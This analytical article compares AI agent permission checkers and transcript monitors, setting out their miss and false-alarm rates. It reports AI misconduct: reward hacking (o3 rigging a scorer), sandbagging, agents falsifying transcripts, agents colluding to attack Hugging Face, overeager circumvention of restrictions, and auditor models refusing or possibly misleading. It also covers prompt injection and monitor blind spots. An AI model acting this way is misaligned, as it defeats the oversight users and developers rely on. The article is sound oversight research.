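Anthropic's version, *auto mode*, appeared on 24 March 2026, the date of Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a blog post about the launch. Anthropic calls the checker a classifier. Claude Code decides as follows whether an action needs the classifier's approval:

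- Reading and searching files changes nothing, so these actions run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one allowing a particular test command.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
- Shell commands, web requests, edits elsewhere on the machine and tasks for other agents go to the classifier.

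The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, including irreversible deletions, searches for usable passwords and changes to shared systems. They also list a few exceptions. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a batch deletion.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, which are the exact commands and other actions the agent requests. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, and it also removes the results of earlier commands because they could contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

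Without the results, the classifier lacks evidence it sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it made up. For the old branches, the classifier would receive the command to delete them, but not a listing that showed who had last worked on each one.

After a block, Claude Code instructs the agent not to work around the refusal. A mistaken block usually leads to one extra attempt rather than ending the session. The March version ended the process if the agent reached the limit on blocks and no user was present to take over. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now continues without the blocked action. This also gives it more chances to propose something harmful that the classifier misses.

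### Two passes over the same text

The classifier's two passes differ only in their final instruction. The first pass is strict, and the second reconsiders the actions that the first blocked. Adding the second pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions, but raised the miss rate on the 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

These figures imply that the second pass released about 95% of the harmless actions it received and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Whether the second pass is worth using depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first pass alone would block about 850 harmless actions and nine dangerous ones, so only about one block in a hundred would be justified. Adding the second pass would reduce those numbers to about 40 and eight, avoiding about 800 wrongful blocks but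 letting through one more dangerous action.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions, which leaves an interval of 9–30% around its miss rate. Narrowing that to three points either side would take around 600 actions. The estimated effect of the second pass depends on even fewer cases, because the rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of five or six actions. (Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the first pass and to compare versions of the classifier's input. Systems tend to do better on cases they were tuned on, so the miss rate on new actions of the same kind could well be higher.

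### Recognising danger and misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review). The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

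Making the classifier stricter about dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because it already identifies the command as dangerous. The agent and the classifier seem to make the same error, which is to treat the same vague request as permission. Anthropic doesn't report how often the two went wrong for the same reason, but the agent's prose can't have caused the classifier's mistake, because the classifier never read it.

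Later versions replace some of this judgment with more exact rules. A user who wants to lift a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. Claude Code also checks for uncommitted work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier, which couldn't have inferred it from the conversation.

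A model still has to apply these rules. A restriction such as "don't push" exists only in the conversation, so the classifier can lose it when Claude Code compresses a long session. To guarantee that a command is blocked, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that denies it in every mode.

### A comparison with human approval

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in a prepared environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run. The classifier judged the same commands, and Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

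| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

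Human testers would have added little to the classifier, even though their training was different. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, not six. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The correlation between their errors is small, and one or two commands could account for it if the study used a few commands many times.

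The testers had no project to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files were at risk. The commands also avoided the classifier's usual weakness, because the vendor had swapped them in and the user's request probably gave the classifier little reason to infer consent. The announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in the experiment, which a full comparison would need. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

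Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

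This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the pipeline flagged. If it flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the share of serious harm in that group would fall without any improvement in safety. The model grader may also favour auto mode. If the classifier wrongly allowed an action because it misread the user's consent, the grader might make the same mistake and record the action as requested.

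Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. Small biases can't easily explain the wide gap in the experiment, but they could explain much of the gap between the flagged sessions.

In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

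### When the request is ambiguous

In April 2026, soon after the launch, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that were vague about which items the agent should act on (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or clear out stored files. Each had a definite right answer, based on the owner, the ticket number and the part of the system involved, but other items closely resembled the right ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when somebody else had a job with almost the same name.

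Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the agent, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that needed no approval | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which run without review. Anthropic's reason for exempting these edits is weaker here, because some of the files recorded the state of the jobs and stored objects, so editing a file changed the system. The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%.

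For the actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 102%, so its verdicts were no better than chance overall. Results varied by task. When the agent tried to cancel jobs by command, the classifier blocked half of the 30 unsafe attempts and about a third of the 17 safe ones. It allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions on branches, even though Anthropic gives deleting branches as an example of what auto mode should stop.

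The classifier doesn't read the results of earlier commands, so it often can't determine who owns a job or a branch. Ji and colleagues suspect that it responds to how sweeping a command looks, without checking whether each target belongs to the user. The classifier missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 78% when the request covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. Auto mode raised the share of requests the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

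Anthropic's 17% and this 81% can both be right because a miss rate depends on which bad actions are tested. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of plainly unauthorised actions and 75% of actions aimed at a near neighbour of the right target. Its miss rate is 16.5% if near neighbours make up a tenth of the dangerous actions, and 75% if they make up all of them. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues chose cases at the boundary of what the user had authorised and counted edits that the classifier never reviewed. They say the two figures aren't comparable. A developer who gives an agent vague instructions on a shared cluster should probably expect a rate closer to 81%.

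Their test has its own limits. They ran each request once, in simulated systems. The agent sometimes couldn't find the usual command-line tool there and edited files instead, so file edits may be rarer in practice. Claude Opus judged which actions were safe, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and rules since April.

### Running the command before approving it

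A classifier can also miss harm because the text of a command doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to remove build files. A file in the project defines what the command does, so it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the *container*, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
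2. It runs the command there with the network disabled, and records changes to files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or other protected data.
3. A model receives a short report of these effects, along with the user's task and the history of the session.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a program that also destroyed a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They then gave the same approving model different information:

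| Information for the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request, command and history | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction, a second opinion from the same model, prevented more harm, but the approver still blocked most of the safe twins. The observed effects gave the approver new evidence, which let it tell the dangerous tasks from the safe ones.

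With auto mode, 62.7% of these dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper was the approver inside Claude Code. On SABER, a wider set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 10.0%. Both setups used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker, so the results are for Anthropic's design but not its models. Wu and colleagues also created the paired tasks, which favour a system that observes effects.

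Caper disables the network because it can't undo anything that has left the container. For the branches, the report would show an attempted connection to the shared server, but the approver would still have to decide whether the user had meant those branches.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and denies it network access. When Codex needs to exceed these limits, it requests permission, and a separate agent reviews the request. For example, deleting branches from a shared server needs network access, so that command would go to the reviewer.

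*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the main agent and the reviewer are separate. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle to overcome. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Reviewing actions in a separate call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

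Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so only 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times. They estimate that stops generally fall roughly 200-fold, though the reduction depends on the sandbox settings and the kind of work.

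On a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. This rate is better evidence of convenience than of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. A user's approval is also weak evidence that an action was safe, since Trębacz and colleagues built the system partly because users approved requests when tired or without understanding them.

The safety tests use largely synthetic cases:

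| Test | Share that Auto-review refused |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Actions caused by prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| The same, with deletion and tampering included | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the additional misses in the wider prompt-injection test involved harms too minor to block. In the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer succeeded if it refused any one action in a sequence, so it had several chances at each case.

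The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but this doesn't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, and its classifier missed only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data.

The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. It might therefore learn who owns a branch, which Anthropic's classifier often couldn't, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker could use to influence it. Anthropic's classifier did worse with the extra text, but a different model with different instructions might not.

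Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This doesn't show that Anthropic's checker is better, because attacks on Claude models with no extra safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. Without review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of them. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

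After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. It interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines the retry too and can refuse it again.

Auto-review never examines actions that stay within the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless. They recommend additional monitoring to catch such a model, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

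### Which models fill the two roles

At launch, auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* listed Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as the available agent models, so some users had the same model in both roles. Claude Code now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier by default, and users choose the agent from a wider range that includes Sonnet, Opus, Haiku and Fable models. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the agent's model usually also serves as the classifier, but an Opus model checks a Fable agent. Users can also choose a different classifier.

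These defaults don't cover every session. Anthropic's servers now review many actions as part of the session's model requests, and in those cases Claude Code doesn't send a separate request to Sonnet 5.

The reviewer in Codex is harder to identify. Trębacz and colleagues said it was GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning budget, and reported that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted. But *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) describes a 16 April change to the Codex code that replaced the name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review". OpenAI can presumably change which model that label refers to without telling users.

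OpenAI announced in its July 2026 release notes that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement. Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a software vendor's help page, reports that the hidden reviewer appeared in some menus as a duplicate entry for GPT-5.6 Terra. On this thin evidence, the reviewer is probably a version of Terra. If so, a user who chooses Terra as the agent would have closely related configurations, or even the same model, as agent and reviewer.

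Published miss rates may not apply to the pair of models in a given session, because either company can change the reviewer and the user can change the agent. The 17% miss rate for auto mode, for example, came from a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6.

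## Monitors that read agents' transcripts

A checker that approves one action at a time can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look acceptable. A *transcript monitor* reads the record of a whole session, including what the agent read, wrote and ran, so it can judge the steps together. It usually reviews the steps after they have run, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it often finds harm too late to prevent it.

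A transcript monitor can also help against an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review may not stop such an agent. But if developers suspect a new model of deceiving its users, they can't fully rely on the same model to read its transcripts. The usual alternative is a trusted monitor, an older or smaller model that developers believe is too limited to plan and sustain a deception. Those limits also make it worse at following what a stronger agent has done.

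### Weak but different, or strong but similar

Suppose a developer can use a strong monitor, which is the same model as the agent, or a weak one, which is an older model. In some bad sessions the agent does something harmful that it considers acceptable, and the strong monitor tends to consider it acceptable too. The strong monitor misses 90% of these shared faults but only 5% of other bad sessions. The weak monitor misses 40% of both kinds. With these invented rates, the overall miss rate depends on how common shared faults are:

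| Share of bad sessions with a shared fault | Strong monitor misses | Weak monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 40% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 39% | 40% | 15.6% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 40% | 25.8% |

The two monitors are equally good when about 41% of bad sessions involve a shared fault. In every row, running both and raising an alarm when either flags a session misses fewer bad sessions than using one alone. It also combines their false alarms, so two monitors that each wrongly flag 5% of good sessions could together flag up to 10%. The last column assumes that the monitors miss sessions of each kind independently. Some transcripts are hard for any reader, so the real figures would probably be higher, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures.

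A developer seldom knows which row applies and can't find out from the strong monitor's alarms, because they contain few of the shared faults. The sessions that only the weak monitor flags are more informative. If people read those sessions and find many that are plainly bad, the strong monitor is probably missing them for some reason other than difficulty.

Hossain and colleagues found little correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models, but a small monitor trained to imitate the agent's model may have inherited its faults. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They list the monitors' trustworthiness as one of six claims for independent evaluators to test inside AI companies, separate from whether the monitors are capable enough to detect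 a rogue agent.

### One strong model reading another's sessions

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system in which a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the sessions of its staff's coding agents after they ended. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor read the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, looked for conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. A month later, Auto-review also used GPT-5.4 Thinking, so one model could have acted as agent, approver and monitor in the same session.

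OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The company had found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions while pursuing a user's goal. Some had tried to upload files to the public internet, and some to plant instructions in their messages to users. It had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

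The failures the monitor found are good evidence that a strong model can recognise overeager behaviour in a similar model. Finding no scheming is much weaker evidence that there was none. If the monitor would miss 90% of scheming cases, it would miss both of two cases 81% of the time.

OpenAI has defended using its most powerful models by saying that the main fault it sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. It also has several monitors, including older models, read each session, so its setup is closer to the last column of the table than to either monitor alone.

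A monitor can limit harm only if people act on its alarms quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. The monitor also has to receive the session. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports outside evaluators' estimate that about 10% of the Codex traffic eligible for monitoring went unmonitored from May to July 2026. With a gap of that size, a monitor that missed 5% of the bad sessions it read would miss 14.5% of all bad sessions, if they were equally common in the unmonitored traffic.

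### The cost of a 5% false alarm rate

OpenAI's findings don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many bad sessions there were. Measuring a miss rate requires transcripts in which the misbehaviour has already been identified. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published transcripts of agents working on its benchmark tasks, in which human reviewers had labelled the agents' misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests of AI auditors on these transcripts and added newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

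Hall and Thompson examined two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* is cheating to get a high score without doing the task properly. *Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a contest problem, and it altered the scoring function so that its program would always pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission. Every auditor agreed with the human label. An agent that cheated without explaining itself would be harder to catch.

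The sandbagging result needs more caution because all the cases were synthetic, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. Researchers typically produced them by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then removing the instructions from its reasoning. The auditors therefore succeeded on sabotage that a model carried out on request, and a model with its own reason to underperform might behave differently.

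A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but good sessions usually far outnumber bad ones. OpenTools puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98%. At that rate, an auditor reading 100,000 sessions would produce these alarms:

| Bad sessions | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 100 | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

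A reviewer spending ten minutes on each alarm would need about 850 hours to find the 98 bad sessions in the last row. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. OpenTools also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which these rates would produce if about 3% of sessions were bad.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An investigator can correct such an estimate for the auditor's known errors:

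share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the auditor flags 30% of sessions, the formula gives an estimate of about 27%, which hardly changes if the false alarm rate is actually 5.5% rather than 5%. If the auditor flags only 6%, the estimate is about 1.1%, and the same error would halve it. So the method works well for common misbehaviour but poorly for the rare, serious kind.

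A model may also refuse to act as an auditor. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs, and Hall and Thompson didn't rewrite the prompt to persuade them, because they wanted results comparable with METR's. A system that uses such a model has to treat a refusal as an alarm, or the session goes unread.

Hall and Thompson's main results show that AI auditors can recognise many kinds of misbehaviour. But Hall and Thompson had not yet tested whether models favour agents from their own company, so these results don't distinguish misses that any reader would make from those caused by similarity between auditor and agent.

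### Several layers of monitoring

A developer can reduce false alarms by checking each alarm again before people see it. If another auditor had the same error rates and its errors were independent, rechecking the 5,093 alarms in the last row would leave about 250 false alarms and 96 of the 98 real ones. But an innocent session that looks suspicious to one reader will often look suspicious to a similar reader of the same text, so the second check needs different evidence.

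OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response:

- *Activation probes* read the agent's hidden states. They are small, so they can cover a great deal of traffic cheaply.
- A model-based reviewer examines the agent's behaviour, much as GPT-5.4 Thinking did in the March system.
- An investigative agent can look for evidence as well as read it. For the old branches, such an agent could find out who had last worked on each one.
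- An automated investigation is the last layer before people respond.

The probes differ most from a model checking itself. They learn from labelled examples, so they don't depend on whether the model considers the behaviour acceptable. Tan and colleagues' probes caught many errors that a model repeated in every sample. A probe may still miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training examples.

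Probes could also become more important as written reasoning reveals less. In a statement quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessors. It expected that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour, and it was investigating activation-based methods as an alternative.

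If each layer of a monitoring system reads only what the previous one flagged, the developer learns how many alarms were false but not how many bad sessions the probes missed. The developer can estimate that number by also sending the reviewer a random share of the unflagged sessions. Suppose the probes flag 2,000 of 100,000 sessions, and the reviewer also receives a random 2% of the rest, or 1,960 sessions. If two of those turn out to be bad, the probes probably missed about 100 in all. With only two cases, a 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 360, so the developer would need a larger sample for a precise estimate.

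The random sample can reveal only misconduct that the later layers detect, so if the probes and the reviewer miss the same kind, a larger sample won't reveal it. People, or a model that makes different errors, therefore have to read part of the sample too. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows what the monitors should find, and has people attack the system.

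### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident gives a more detailed account of models reading other models' transcripts. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test scored them.

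*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much for them to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

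GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. An internal OpenAI model made up about 95%. In the larger of two overlapping sets of transcripts, 122 of 1,196 came from Sol. The investigators therefore had Sol read some of its own sessions and many more by another OpenAI model.

The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. In one session, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-looking description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the account might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the project's owner might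 have too.

Sol seems to have given too much weight to a supposed permission, as Anthropic's classifier did in most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. But the classifier never read the agent's explanations, while Sol read millions of tokens of the agents' reasoning. Sol may have been lenient because it judges permission as the agents do, or because that much reasoning from one side would influence any reader.

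The investigation can't show which explanation is right, because no model from another company read the same transcripts. The remedy depends on the answer, as it did in the earlier experiments on presentation. A developer could test the explanations by giving the transcripts to an unrelated model, and by giving Sol the actions without the reasoning. If removing the reasoning made Sol much stricter, the text would be the main cause. If only the unrelated model was stricter, shared judgment would be the more likely explanation.

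Other errors had little to do with viewpoint. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators took a while to notice some mistakes. Counts also depended on how Sol interpreted its instructions. It found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, whereas earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

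The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Sol found 96 that an agent had partly falsified, and the investigators knew of at least one more that it missed. All the known falsifications were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Even a reader with perfect judgment can reach the wrong conclusion from a transcript the agent has altered.

Wijk and colleagues could check some conclusions against separate records. They searched the transcripts for the actions that produced 100 random messages from the board, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. They also compared their reconstructed times for 20 actions with exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such checks are much harder for questions about an agent's motives, where Sol's sympathy for the agents would matter most.

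The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but they also say that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available. Sol is therefore useful for finding passages worth reading but less suitable for deciding what they mean, although the investigators often had to use it for both.

### Shared error and deliberate coordination

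Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. During the attack, it had cooperated with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading their transcripts might have made cooperation seem more natural. The researchers noticed no specific lies, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

A deceptive model might coordinate with a copy of itself. This is different from a shared error, in which both configurations try to judge correctly but make the same mistake.

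The two problems call for different evidence. An honest checker will tend to make the same errors on labelled examples, so a developer can measure them and try to reduce them with better information or further training. A good score on those examples shows that a checker can recognise misconduct, but not that it will always report it, so the developer also needs some reason to trust the checker's motives, or an independent reader of the transcripts who can contradict it. This is the strongest argument for keeping a trusted monitor even when it catches fewer ordinary mistakes than the latest model.

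Detection is easier for now because agents have limited ability to conceal what they do. Rein notes that recent incidents left much evidence in reasoning and logs, but argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as other critical security infrastructure.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic withheld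 from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
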